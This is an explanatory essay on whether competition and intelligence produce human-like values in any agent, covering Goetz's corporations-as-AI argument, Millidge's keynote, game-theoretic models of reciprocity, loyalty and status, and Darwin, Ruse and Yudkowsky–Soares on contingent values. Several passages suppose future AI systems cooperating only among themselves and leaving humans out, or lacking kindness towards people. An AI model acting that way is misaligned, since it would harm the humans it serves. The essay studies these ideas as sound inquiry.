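# Do competition and intelligence produce human-like values, whatever an agent is made of?

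## The claim, its origin and the terms it uses

People care about loyalty, allies, social standing, possessions, independence and power. Some explanations attribute this to humans having a primate body, a brain with certain built-in rewards and a particular evolutionary past. Others attribute it to the situation in which humans evolved and still live, where agents compete for limited resources and have to deal with one another to get them. If the situation explains these values, animals, organisations or machines in a similar situation should come to care about much the same things.

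Phil Goetz (2011) argued for this claim in *The UFAI among us*, a short post on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", the forum's term for a machine whose goals conflict with human welfare.) Goetz's example was the business corporation, described as an artificial intelligence that happens to use people as components. It is a poor design because information travels easily down the hierarchy but badly up it, and Goetz compared it to the AI of the 1970s. A corporation also cannot rewrite its employees' values to match its own. Goetz observed that corporations nevertheless end up acting much as people do. They value loyalty, alliances, status, resources, independence and power. They have to work out whom to trust, when to make or break an alliance, and how much to give up now for later benefit.

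Goetz also argued that corporations, like people, started out as cutthroat competitors and then developed structures for cooperation. Goetz paired oligarchy with the guild, feudalism with the keiretsu (a Japanese group of firms that hold one another's shares), voters with stockholders, and criminal law with contract law. The pairs appear in a single parenthesis, without dates or cases. They are weak evidence that the two histories were independent, because the people who set up guilds and stockholder votes already lived in human societies and could borrow from them.

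From all this Goetz concluded that neither hardware nor the accidents of history explain human values. Goetz called them instead a "predictable, repeatable response" that one should expect wherever agents compete and have reached "a particular level of intelligence". Goetz inferred that the ethics of corporations should be a good guide to the values that other artificial intelligences will start out with. In numbered steps the argument runs as follows:

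1. Corporations have values of their own, among them loyalty, alliances, status, resources, independence and power.
2. Humans have these values too.
3. Corporations differ from humans in their physical make-up and in their needs.
4. Corporations did not simply take these values over from the people inside them.
5. Corporations and humans both face competition, and both have at least a certain level of intelligence.
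6. If two kinds of agent have the same values and little else in common besides competition and intelligence, then competition and intelligence probably explain the values.
7. So human values are a predictable response to competition and intelligence, and agents with other hardware would arrive at them as well.

Goetz left the sixth step unstated, and it carries a good deal of weight for an inference from one comparison.

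In the lecture slides *An Existing Ecologically Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, Benjamin Kuipers counts corporations as agents because they own property, sign contracts, employ people, sue and stand trial. But he also gives different goals to different "species" of corporate entity, which include churches, unions and governments as well as profit-making firms. That variety does not fit easily with a single list of six values.

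The fourth step drew the most obvious objection, that corporations act like humans because humans run them. In Goetz's reply, Joe works for Apple, wants more money for himself, and thinks giving to Amnesty International is more ethical than giving to Apple. If Apple simply took on Joe's values, it would give its money to Joe and to Amnesty. Instead, it pursues money for itself. The "me" in "more money for me" now refers to Apple, and Joe had no reason to bring that about, so Goetz concluded that Joe did not consciously direct the process. One commenter replied that founders build a company to make money because they themselves want wages or dividends, and that if they had wanted cheese, the company would pursue cheese. Goetz's argument counts against the idea that employees steer a company towards their own ends, but owners may still have given the company an end of its own in order to serve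 theirs. Only evidence about how firms behave could settle whether they did.

### Values, intelligence and hardware

In this argument, a value is a lasting disposition of an agent to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others. The definition does not require feeling or consciousness, because that would exclude corporations from the start. Observers therefore have to infer values from behaviour, which is often ambiguous. Goetz emphasised this problem in an earlier essay, *Only humans can have human values*. Suppose a moth circles a lamp because it steers by holding a constant angle to the moon. It might have a belief about the moon, a preference for the angle, or just a motor program, and Goetz thought there was no principled way to choose among these. He concluded that a value consists of an agent's knowledge, algorithms and environment taken together, so a change in any of them makes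 it a different value.

Taken literally, this contradicts the later post, since a corporation shares neither a person's algorithms nor most of a person's environment. The two positions are compatible only if values are described in general terms. A liking for fat, sugar and salt depends on an animal having a certain kind of digestion, but almost any agent could prefer more resources to fewer. Goetz came close to saying this in the essay when he remarked that the parts of human values one can pin down are evolutionarily stable and "seldom distinctly human". Much of the dispute therefore depends on how general the description is. A more general description makes it easier to find convergence, the independent arrival of different lineages or systems at the same trait, but the finding then reveals less about what humans in particular care about.

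Philosophers usually use "intrinsic value" to mean the worth a thing has "for its own sake", as *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (Zimmerman and Bradley, 2025) puts it. The question about corporations and machines concerns the agent's attitude. An agent values something intrinsically if it favours that thing for its own sake, even when the thing brings nothing else, and instrumentally if it favours the thing only because doing so serves another of its goals. Someone who wants money to pay the rent values it instrumentally, but a miser who will never spend it probably does not. One commenter thought that the values on Goetz's list were instrumental, and that alliances, status, power and resources were not basic human values.

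In a competitive environment, agents contend for limited resources, and the less successful lose influence or disappear. Competition alone cannot be enough for Goetz's claim, since plants compete for light without anything one would call loyalty. This is presumably why the claim also includes intelligence, which here means the ability to find effective means to one's goals across a range of situations. The definition cannot require those goals to be sensible, or there would be nothing left to dispute. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Caplan (2016) quotes, holds that intelligence can serve any compact goal, while Goetz's claim implies that under competition it will tend to serve certain goals more than others. Goetz credited corporations with more intellectual capacity than a person but similar values, so the "particular level" of intelligence in the claim has to be a minimum, though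 Goetz did not say how high.

"Hardware" can mean the material an agent is made of, such as neurons, silicon or, for a corporation, people and paperwork. It can also mean the agent's built-in design, including any innate drives, which are tendencies to find certain things rewarding or unpleasant, such as company or pain. A perfect silicon copy of a human brain would change the material and keep the design. A brain that took no pleasure in company would have a different design, even if it were made of ordinary neurons. The claim that the silicon copy would keep human values is fairly modest. Goetz needs the bolder claim that agents without human drives would come to human values anyway. Corporations matter to the argument because they have no pain, hunger or childhood.

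### Why a value exists and how it works

Ernst Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, separated proximate causes from ultimate ones, a distinction that removes one confusion here. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, explain that ultimate explanations concern why a behaviour exists and proximate explanations concern how it works. Mayr's own example, retold in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, was a warbler that left his New Hampshire porch for the south on the night of 25 August. The proximate cause was the bird's physiology and its response to the season. The ultimate cause was that ancestors with the same heritable habit reproduced successfully. The warbler itself need not have reproduction, or anything else, as a goal.

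The word "ultimate" has caused trouble because it suggests a deeper or better explanation. Mayr later recommended "evolutionary" instead, according to Nesse (2018) in *Tinbergen's four questions*. Laland and colleagues (2013), in *More on how and why*, prefer to speak of function, mechanism and evolutionary history, but they still insist that how and why questions need different answers. In Nesse's example, a doctor who has described how the body detects an infection and raises its temperature has not yet explained what advantage the capacity for fever gave.

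Values need both kinds of explanation too. Selection, the process by which variants that do better in an environment become more common in it, can preserve loyalty only by preserving the nervous systems that produce loyal behaviour. In any living animal, then, a value comes from both the environment, which is part of the ultimate explanation, and the hardware, which is the proximate one. Saying that human values come from competition rather than from hardware would be the same mistake as saying that the warbler flies south because of its ancestors rather than because of its hormones.

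The sensible reading of Goetz's claim is that agents with a different starting design, but in a similar competition and with similar intelligence, would have ended up with the same values, whatever the mechanism. The opposing view is that values are contingent, meaning they depend on particular past events that could easily have gone another way.

### How strong the claim is, and what would test it

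The claim has at least three versions. The weakest is that under competition, intelligent agents will keep bargains, form alliances and seek resources when doing so pays, whatever they are made of. A stronger version is that they will have drives, which are lasting tendencies, such as loyalty or status-seeking, that operate even when they bring no gain in a particular case. The strongest is that they will share people's final values, the things people value for their own sake, including kindness. Evidence for a weaker version does not establish a stronger one. For example, a firm that pays its suppliers on time may do so only because it fears a lawsuit.

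Goetz wrote that corporations "develop values", which is a claim about more than behaviour, but kindness is not among the six. One commenter objected that human values are about how we treat those outside the competition. Goetz himself wrote that if corporations had come to resemble humans by convergent evolution, we should expect them to treat humans as humans treat cattle. The post therefore supports at most the claim about drives, although readers could take the phrase "human values" as a claim about final values.

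A test of any version would vary environment, intelligence or design and hold the other two fixed. If Goetz is right, equally able agents of different designs should develop similar values under the same competition, whereas their values should differ if design matters. On his claim, agents of the same design and ability should also have different values in settings with competition than in settings without it. If ability alone varies, human-like values should appear only above some minimum level of ability.

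Clean test cases are rare. Corporations differ from people in hardware but consist of people, so human influence could also explain any values they share with us. Agents also partly shape their own environment. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* (2017) discusses this kind of feedback, in which organisms' proximate mechanisms alter the conditions under which selection later acts. Two populations that begin in the same environment may soon live in different ones because their hardware differs. If their values then differ, that should count against Goetz, since they started in the same environment.

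### Two games

Much of the theory behind the claim uses two simple games in which two players each choose between a mild move and an aggressive one. The payoffs are usually written T (temptation), R (reward), S (sucker) and P (punishment).

| What happens | Payoff to the first player | Prisoner's dilemma (cap swap) | Hawk-Dove | Hawk-Dove with V = 2, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player aggressive, second mild | T | 3 | V | 2 |
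| Both mild | R | 2 | V/2 | 1 |
| Both aggressive | P | 1 | (V − C)/2 | −4 |
| First player mild, second aggressive | S | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mild move is to cooperate, the aggressive move is to defect, and T > R > P > S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an everyday example. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, but each likes the other's colour better. Each can hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. Each does better by keeping their cap, whatever the other does, so both keep their caps and get 1, when a swap would have given each of them 2.

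Cooperation can become worthwhile when the game is repeated. Let *p* be the probability, after each round, that the two players will meet again, which game theorists call the shadow of the future. Suppose Rose plays Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. If Bill always cooperates, he can expect R/(1 − *p*) in total. If he always defects, he gets T once and P from then on, for an expected total of T + *p*P/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well when *p* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half for the caps. Below that threshold, Bill does better by defecting. (Alternating between the two moves gives the same threshold with these numbers.) People sometimes use this reasoning to explain why customers tip better in a local restaurant than in a distant one. Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, because two players who always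 defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone.

Hawk-Dove, or Chicken, differs only in that mutual aggression is now the worst outcome, so T > R > S > P. Two drivers who reach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends are playing it. Each would like the other to wait, but waiting is far better than crashing. In the biological version, two animals contest a resource worth V. A dove retreats from a hawk, while two hawks fight until one is injured and loses C, which is greater than V. If a fraction *h* of the population are hawks, a hawk gets *h*(V − C)/2 + (1 − *h*)V on average and a dove gets (1 − *h*)V/2. These are equal when *h* = V/C. With V = 2 and C = 10, the figures in Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the population settles at 20% hawks and 80% doves.

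"Settles" refers to a simple rule of selection. In each generation, a strategy's share of the population is multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the average payoff of the whole population. The rule doesn't depend on what the players are made of, which makes Goetz's idea formally attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that the "evolution" may even be cultural, a change in beliefs and norms. What the players are made of still matters, though, because it helps determine the payoffs. An injury has very different consequences for a bird and a company.

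The 20% figure also assumes that the players cannot tell one another apart. When they can, Hawk-Dove has two further stable outcomes, in which one player always plays hawk and the other always gives way. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) set the payoffs T, R, S and P at 5, 0, −2 and −10, and define a dominance relationship as a pair's tendency towards one of these outcomes and not the other. If the two players are equal, the payoffs do not determine which one gives way.

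## The case that competition produces human-like values

Simple games show how competing agents can settle into stable ways of behaving, but not whether their values would come to look like ours. AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that they might in a talk in San Diego in December 2025, published in January 2026 as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI with the full range of human abilities). He discussed a future in which very many AI systems compete and none takes over. He argued that human values themselves came out of harsh competition, in response to some people's fear that competition among AI systems would eliminate every value that does not help in the struggle for resources.

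The argument is that a group whose members work together is far stronger than the individuals around it, so competition favours agents that can cooperate. But anyone who takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing does better still, and if too many do this, cooperation collapses. Lasting cooperation therefore needs defences against cheats. Millidge thinks many human values either are such defences or help cooperation get started.

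Affection and friendship, for example, give an agent partners who will help when it is in trouble. Anger makes people punish those who break the social contract. Envy works against large differences in power, which matter because an agent much stronger than everyone else can ignore their objections. Millidge explains play and curiosity differently, as ways of exploring and learning. He regards more abstract values, such as duty, honour, justice and charity, as cultural. Societies developed them to encourage cooperation, and each generation learns, refines and passes them on. Liberalism likewise lets people who disagree about a great deal trade and live together.

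Millidge explains what these values are good for but offers little evidence that each arose for that reason. The case for envy seems the weakest, since envious people can also hold back someone whose success benefits everyone. Anger has firmer support in theory, though models in which punishment raises cooperation usually need another mechanism, such as reputation, to explain why anyone punishes when doing so leaves them worse off.

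One person who commented on the talk reversed this order, saying that people value friendship first and cooperate as a result. Both accounts can be true, since the feeling of friendship may directly cause people to cooperate, and they may have that feeling in the first place because cooperation is advantageous.

Millidge also denied that hard competition must leave only one kind of winner. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet there are many kinds. An organism has limited energy, so it cannot excel at everything, and each new species creates openings for others. As a type becomes more common, its rivals also benefit more from specialising against it. Similarly, in Hawk-Dove, hawks do better than doves only while hawks are few. But variety among competitors does not mean they have values, and Millidge did not claim that plankton do.

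### Six conditions

Competition alone does not favour cooperation. Suppose helping lowers the helper's fitness by *c* and raises someone else's by a larger amount, *b*. If everyone meets at random and nobody remembers anything, those who never help receive as much help as anyone and lose nothing. Selection then removes the helpers, even though a population of helpers would be better off than one without them. Cooperation lasts only if something directs the benefits back towards those who help. Millidge listed six conditions under which cooperative values can evolve.

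The first is roughly equal power. Agents of similar strength can band together against a bully, but a dictator stronger than all of them combined doesn't need to bargain. Millidge pointed out that there is a large gap between being more powerful than any other agent and being more powerful than all the others combined. Coalitions still matter to an agent in that gap.

Cooperation also requires gains from trade, because two agents have nothing to cooperate about if one's gain is always the other's loss. People usually have something to trade because they want many different things at different times. Millidge expected less trade between an AI that cared only about paper clips and another that cared only about staplers.

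The possibility of cheating is on the list because it is a condition for human-like values, though not for cooperation. Cooperation would be easier without it, but values such as honesty and righteous anger would then serve no purpose. Millidge suggested that AI systems might be able to inspect one another's internal workings so well that deception became impossible. Such systems could cooperate extremely well and have few of the values that humans use to protect cooperation.

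Agents also need memory and reputation, so that how they behave today affects how others treat them later. Communication helps them negotiate and spread reputations, but it matters mainly for cooperation in larger groups, since two agents who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation without it.

The last condition is limited computing power. Agents that cannot work out the consequences of every theft do better with a general rule against stealing. With enough computing power, they might not need the rule.

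Millidge did not claim that these conditions always hold or that competition always produces goodness. In reply to comments, Millidge said that it can, and that it did in human evolution, but that cooperation among AI systems might leave humans out. Several commenters thought such cooperation would be merely strategic.

### Reciprocity

Reciprocity means helping those who help and refusing to help, or punishing, those who do not. The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, here with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Let *p* again be the chance of another round. Suppose Rose cooperates until Bill defects, and then defects forever. Bill can expect a total of 3/(1 − *p*) if he always cooperates and 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) if he always defects. He does better by cooperating when *p* is above (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half, as it was for the caps. With a 90% chance of another round,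 he can expect 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting. With a 30% chance, he can expect about 4.3 from cooperating and 5.4 from defecting.

If Rose plays Tit for Tat instead, steady cooperation is Bill's best choice only when they have a higher chance of meeting again. Because Rose forgives him each time he cooperates, Bill can alternate between defecting and cooperating, getting 5 and then 0. Alternating is worth 5/(1 − *p*²), which is more than steady cooperation brings unless *p* is at least two thirds. When *p* is 0.6, for example, Bill gets about 7.8 by alternating, 7.5 by cooperating and 6.5 by always defecting. How long a relationship has to last to sustain cooperation therefore depends on how the partner punishes defection.

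In the talk, Millidge described tit-for-tat as starting with a refusal to cooperate, but it starts by cooperating. Two players who defected first and then copied each other would never cooperate. Millidge also called a forgiving version of tit-for-tat the optimal strategy, but no strategy is best against all others, because a player has to make the first move before knowing what kind of partner it has. The best first move is to defect if the partner always defects, but to cooperate if the partner cooperates until the first defection and the game will last long enough.

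Tit for Tat owes much of its fame to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In the first, 14 invited programs and one that moved at random played 200-round matches against each other. The second had 63 programs. Tit for Tat had the highest total score both times, although it can never outscore its partner in a match. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the first tournament to see how much the result depended on the format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups in all 756,756 possible ways and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for Tat won only 11% of these tournaments, while two other programs won 30% and about 25%.

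The more robust finding in that reanalysis is that the eight programs that were never the first to defect won a combined 99.7% of the tournaments. This supports a general disposition to begin by cooperating better than it supports any particular rule, at least among the programs that people happened to enter.

Forgiveness can also help sustain cooperation. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they can keep punishing each other for a long time. A version that sometimes overlooks a defection can restore cooperation. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) studied a class of strategies they call partners. A partner never defects first, and anyone who plays against it does best by cooperating fully. A strategy that remembers only the last few rounds can be a partner even when its opponent has a longer memory.

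Outside the game, reciprocity also requires help to be a small sacrifice for the giver and valuable to the receiver. The biologist Robert Trivers added that the two must be likely to meet again and trust each other, according to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*. These conditions don't require flesh or neurons, and a pair of trading firms could meet them.

### Loyalty

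A group can beat individuals only if its members stay in it. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal are equally strong and repeatedly compete for a prize worth 6. Without alliances, each wins a third of the time and gets 2 on average. If Ann and Bea ally and share the prize, each gets 3 and Cal gets nothing. Cal can then offer Bea 4 to change sides and still keep 2. In a single contest Bea should accept, but Ann would then have reason to make a counter-offer, and no alliance would be stable.

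Suppose instead that after each contest there is a chance *p* of another, and that agents shut out anyone who has changed sides. If Bea deserts, she gets 4 once and nothing afterwards, because Ann and Cal then ally against her. If she stays, she can expect 3/(1 − *p*) in total, which is more than 4 when *p* exceeds one quarter. Even if Cal offers her the whole prize, staying is better when *p* exceeds one half.

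An unreliable ally can be worse than none. If Bea deserts Ann in more than a third of contests, Ann averages less than the 2 she would get if nobody formed alliances. Agents who need allies therefore have reason to seek loyal ones and to become known for loyalty themselves. The example depends on Millidge's condition of roughly equal power, since an agent stronger than the other two together could take the prize alone. Loyalty can also be bad for outsiders, because Ann and Bea's alliance leaves Cal with nothing.

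### Status

The talk has little about status beyond the remarks on envy, but Hawk-Dove supplies an argument for it. In the earlier example, with a prize of 2 and 20% hawks, everyone averages 0.8 per contest. They would average 1 if nobody were injured, but two hawks meet in 4% of contests, and the resulting injuries lower that average by 0.2.

A convention about who yields can remove this loss. If whoever arrives second always gives way, the first arrival gets 2 and the second gets nothing, so agents who arrive first half the time average 1. Nobody gains by breaking the rule alone, because a second arrival who fights can expect −4 instead of 0, and a first arrival who plays dove gets 1 instead of 2. The opposite rule, that the first arrival gives way, would be just as stable.

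In a dominance hierarchy, the lower-ranked individual in a contest always yields and gets nothing, which is less than the 0.8 it would average in a population without ranks. But yielding is better for it than fighting, as long as its rival is ready to fight, so the hierarchy is stable even though the benefits go to those at the top. An agent that moves above a rival gains 2 in every later contest with it, so any agent that can affect its own rank has a reason to seek status.

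This explains dominance better than it explains prestige, the respect that people give freely. Prestige might come from reputation instead, because people gain by dealing with someone known to be skilled or generous.

### Five routes to cooperation

Evolutionary theorists commonly list five ways selection can favour costly help. Each has a simple rule, where *b* and *c* are again the benefit and cost of helping.

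| Route | Why helping can pay | Rule | If *b* is three times *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatives carry copies of the helper's genes | Relatedness greater than *c*/*b* | Help full siblings (1/2) but not cousins (1/8) |
| Direct reciprocity | The partner returns the help | Chance of meeting again greater than *c*/*b* | The chance must exceed 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | Others help those with a good reputation | Chance of knowing someone's reputation greater than *c*/*b* | The chance must exceed 1/3 |
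| Network reciprocity | Helpers form clusters and help each other | *b*/*c* greater than the average number of neighbours | Fewer than three neighbours |
| Group selection | Groups of helpers grow and split faster | *b*/*c* greater than 1 + *n*/*m*, for *m* groups of at most *n* members | Groups of ten need more than five groups |

The rule for direct reciprocity is the earlier threshold in another form. If T = *b*, R = *b* − *c* and P = 0, then (T − R)/(T − P) equals *c*/*b*. All five rules come from simplified models. The group selection rule, for instance, assumes that selection is weak and groups seldom split.

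Group selection also qualifies Millidge's point about the strength of groups. Groups of cooperators grow faster than groups of cheats, but cheats do better than cooperators within any mixed group. Cooperation spreads only if the advantage to the group is large enough to outweigh the cheats' advantage within it.

Some of the five routes carry over better than others to agents with different hardware. Direct reciprocity needs only partners who recognise each other and are likely to meet again. Indirect reciprocity requires more intelligence, because agents must keep track of how others treat one another, which gives some support to the intelligence part of Goetz's claim. Kin selection depends on how a species inherits its traits. Much of what people value most, including love for their children, probably owes a great deal to kin selection. A corporation or a program might keep its bargains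 for the same reasons we do without having anything like parental love.

### Would aliens share our values?

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum discussed a similar question about life on other planets in Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021), arguing that evolution faces the same constraints everywhere. Flight evolved separately in birds, bats, pterosaurs and insects, and all of them use wings because there are few other ways to fly. Kershenbaum thinks that social life is also constrained, though by the mathematics of evolution rather than by physics, and that two organisms on any planet will cooperate if both benefit.

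In Nautilus' *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021), Kershenbaum argues that complex life has to build up gradually and that natural selection is the only process known to scientists that could do this. Selection will occur wherever traits vary, pass to offspring and affect survival or reproduction, whatever the biochemistry. He also suggests that intelligence on Earth probably has a lot to do with managing social relationships, remembering favours and planning alliances, though he admits that nobody knows much about why it evolved. If he is right, any species clever enough to build a radio telescope may have a long history of reciprocity.

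Kershenbaum does not expect aliens to resemble us closely. We have four limbs only because a fish with four fins came ashore almost 400 million years ago, and we could easily have had six. Aliens might also differ in ways that matter more for values. He told Quanta Magazine that much cooperation on Earth depends on relatedness, and that we do not know what serves as genes in aliens. Their social lives might therefore be completely different from ours.

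In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that we could talk to intelligent aliens because they would think in ways similar to ours. All problem-solvers have limited time, space and materials, and Minsky expected that managing these would lead them to ideas of objects, causes and goals. He also thought that some ideas are so much simpler than any alternative that every search will come across them. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow had once examined the first few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs. Most of them stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted.

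Minsky's argument is about ways of thinking more than values. He called his arguments "very weak", and he assumed that the aliens would want to cooperate, which is part of what Millidge set out to explain. He thought ideas simple enough to be nearly universal might help in arranging trade. A rule such as "cooperate first, then copy" is also very simple, so unrelated kinds of agents may discover it. But Minsky expected his principle to fail for complicated things, which can vary in many ways, and human values as a whole are surely complicated.

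Some people chiefly concerned with the very long-term future have extended this kind of reasoning to civilisations that spread through space. In one version, such civilisations emerge from a series of races in which most entrants drop out, first between forms of life, then between planets, species, regions, political systems and companies, and finally between the individuals who influence the first superintelligent machines. Each race narrows the range of winners, so the winners' values should vary less than those of intelligent beings in general. Shared problems would narrow the range further. For example, any large society has to get people to contribute to common projects and has to trust those who act on its behalf, which favours norms of accountability and honesty.

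The proponent of this version acknowledges leaving out the arguments against it. One difficulty is that nearly everything known about the later races comes from human history, so the winners' traits may be peculiar to humans. Another is that the final winners would probably be intelligent, wealthy and eager for power or status. Such filters might make civilisations more alike without making them kinder.

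### Many stable outcomes

The derivations for reciprocity, loyalty and status show that certain behaviour is stable under stated conditions. Agents who expect to meet again can do well by keeping agreements and standing by their allies, and agents who risk damaging fights can do well by respecting a ranking. What an agent is made of affects these results only through the payoffs, so the derivations are good support for the weakest version of Goetz's claim, which is about behaviour. They do not show that agents will have lasting drives to behave in these ways, or that they will care about one another.

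Repeated games have many equilibria, so stability alone is not enough to predict which behaviour will appear. The folk theorems, a group of results in game theory, show that almost any outcome can be stable if players care enough about future payoffs and each gets more than it could guarantee itself.

Some of these outcomes are plainly unfair. With the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Bill might always cooperate while Rose cooperates only every other round, with both defecting forever if either breaks the pattern. Rose averages about 4 a round and Bill about 1.5, half of what he would get from full cooperation. Yet with a 90% chance of another round, Bill has no reason to break the pattern, since he would get only 1 a round from then on. Competition and intelligence could lead two agents to this arrangement or to an equal one.

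Different mechanisms can also serve the same function. One commenter on Millidge's talk thought that other tool-using, social creatures could have instincts that differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Another described affection as a range, from merely associating certain companions with food to seeking out their company, grooming them and trying to further their interests. Both ends of that range could sustain some cooperation, but only the second looks much like human friendship. A species' place in the range may depend on the drives it started with and the accidents of its history.

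## The case that human values depend on the particular brain and history of humans

If several drives can sustain the same cooperation, a creature's starting drives and past accidents may decide which ones it ends up with. People who take this view usually accept that competition shaped human values, but they deny that it would have shaped another kind of mind in the same way.

### Darwin's hive-bees

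Charles Darwin came close to holding both views in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874). He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would "inevitably" acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. He reasoned that social instincts are always present, whereas hunger fades once the animal has eaten and is hard to recall vividly. An animal able to look back on its actions would therefore notice when it had followed a passing desire instead of a lasting social instinct, and it would feel dissatisfied. Language would then allow the community to express its wishes, and habit would strengthen obedience to them.

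Like Goetz, Darwin required a certain level of intelligence. But he also required the animal to enjoy company and feel some sympathy before it became intelligent, so part of its design matters from the start.

Darwin also denied that every conscience would demand the same things. If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a "sacred duty" to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted it, because he understood that many human societies had limited theirs by killing infant girls. Another critic, Frances Power Cobbe, complained that the example reversed social duty. Darwin answered that bees had acquired these instincts for the good of their community.

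Darwin's example supports the view that environment shapes values, since the duties change when he changes the conditions of life. For the same reason, it counts against the view that human values are general. Hives compete for food much as bands of people do, so the phrase "competitive environment" describes both and doesn't explain why their duties differ. Goetz could reply that bees and people share the value of serving their own community. That is true, but this value is general enough to include killing one's brothers, so we learn little about human morality from it.

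Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, took up the theme in a 1985 essay, *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* He later told Tamler Sommers, in *An Interview with Michael Ruse*, that morality is an invention "of the genes rather than of humans". If so, what counts as wrong on Andromeda should depend on how the Andromedans evolved. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Edward O. Wilson criticised philosophers who treat ethical premises like mathematical propositions, independent of human evolution.

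Wilson, an entomologist, also imagined an intelligent insect-like society and listed its customs beside an anthropologist's list of human universals. The imagined society has cannibalism, sterile workers and deference to a queen, but more than half of its customs also appear on the human list, including ethics, law, trade, gift-giving and differences of status. Wilson made the society up, so the overlap is not evidence about real aliens. Still, he kept these customs even though he considered human nature only one possible "hodgepodge" among many.

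### Empathy as a shortcut

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer a more detailed history of kindness in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their account begins with competition among our ancestors, who lived among rivals and shifting alliances and needed to know who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but an ape has a great advantage in predicting another ape because their brains are similar. It can imagine having the other's preferences and knowledge and see what it would then do.

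So far this is only a method of prediction, and a ruthless ape could use it too. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the method was never fully separate from the ape's own feelings, so that imagining someone else's pain came to hurt a little. This would explain why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe.

Our ancestors needed allies, mates and relatives before they could reason explicitly about the advantages of having them. Selection therefore favoured feelings that were a rough substitute for that reasoning, and in humans friendship, romantic love and family love merged into a general goodwill. If our ancestors had been better at reasoning when they began to form larger groups, they might never have needed that goodwill.

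Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they became very social. These aliens can sense what fraction of their genes they share with another individual, such as 50% or 12.5%, and they form alliances only on the basis of kinship or explicit agreement. They might cooperate very well without anything like human friendship. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders such as us.

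They expect kindness to be even rarer in AI. Developers train most AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors. The network does not start with a human-like brain it could use to model people. It has no toes and feels no pain, so it has to learn from scratch that stubbing a toe hurts.

The supplement also compares minds with arms. Biological arms have soft skin and a blood supply because of what evolution could easily build. Robot arms use metal and electricity instead, so someone who had seen only biological arms would be wrong to conclude that every arm needs skin and blood. Yudkowsky and Soares think that human feelings are similar, and that a different kind of mind could do the same work without them. (They add that culture brought further accidents, such as the part they believe Christianity played in the idea that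 all people have equal worth.) But even a robot arm needs joints and a source of power to reach and lift, and the comparison doesn't establish whether kindness is similarly necessary for a mind or, like skin and blood, just one way that evolution solved a problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares call their history a guess and think the truth is probably more tangled. An objection Darwin made to an earlier theory also applies to theirs. Adam Smith and Alexander Bain had traced sympathy to the memory of one's own pain. Darwin objected that this could not explain why we feel so much more for someone we love than for someone we hardly know, since the sight of suffering should revive the memory in both cases. Similarly, if predicting people led us to feel for them, we should also feel for our enemies, because we try to predict them too. Darwin himself thought selection strengthened sympathy because communities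 with many sympathetic members flourished.

Another essay, *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?*, accepts that the shortcut produced empathy, but adds that empathy lasted because it also gave a strategic advantage. This considerably weakens the case for contingency. Empathy may have begun as an accident, but selection would presumably have removed it if it had only made those who had it easy to exploit.

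### Innate social drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks that if pleasure in our own happiness leaked over to other people's, the leak could not last even one lifetime. In *Against empathy-by-default*, he points out that tofu and feta look alike, yet liking tofu does not make adults like feta. A child might expect to like both, but the first bite corrects the mistake. Similarly, eating tofu fills me up, while a friend's eating it leaves me hungry, so a brain that learns from reward will soon treat these as different events. Any pleasure that leaks from my happiness to my friend's should disappear just as quickly, unless something innate keeps it going.

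Byrnes was replying to Millidge, who had argued in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy arises by default in brains like ours. In Millidge's account, no animal can try every situation, so its brain estimates how rewarding a new one would be from similar ones it has experienced. The brain represents the animal's own pain and another's pain in partly the same way, because separate concepts for self and others would need at least twice the storage and data. Its reward estimates for one therefore carry over to the other. Evolution can then strengthen this basic empathy or suppress it towards rivals.

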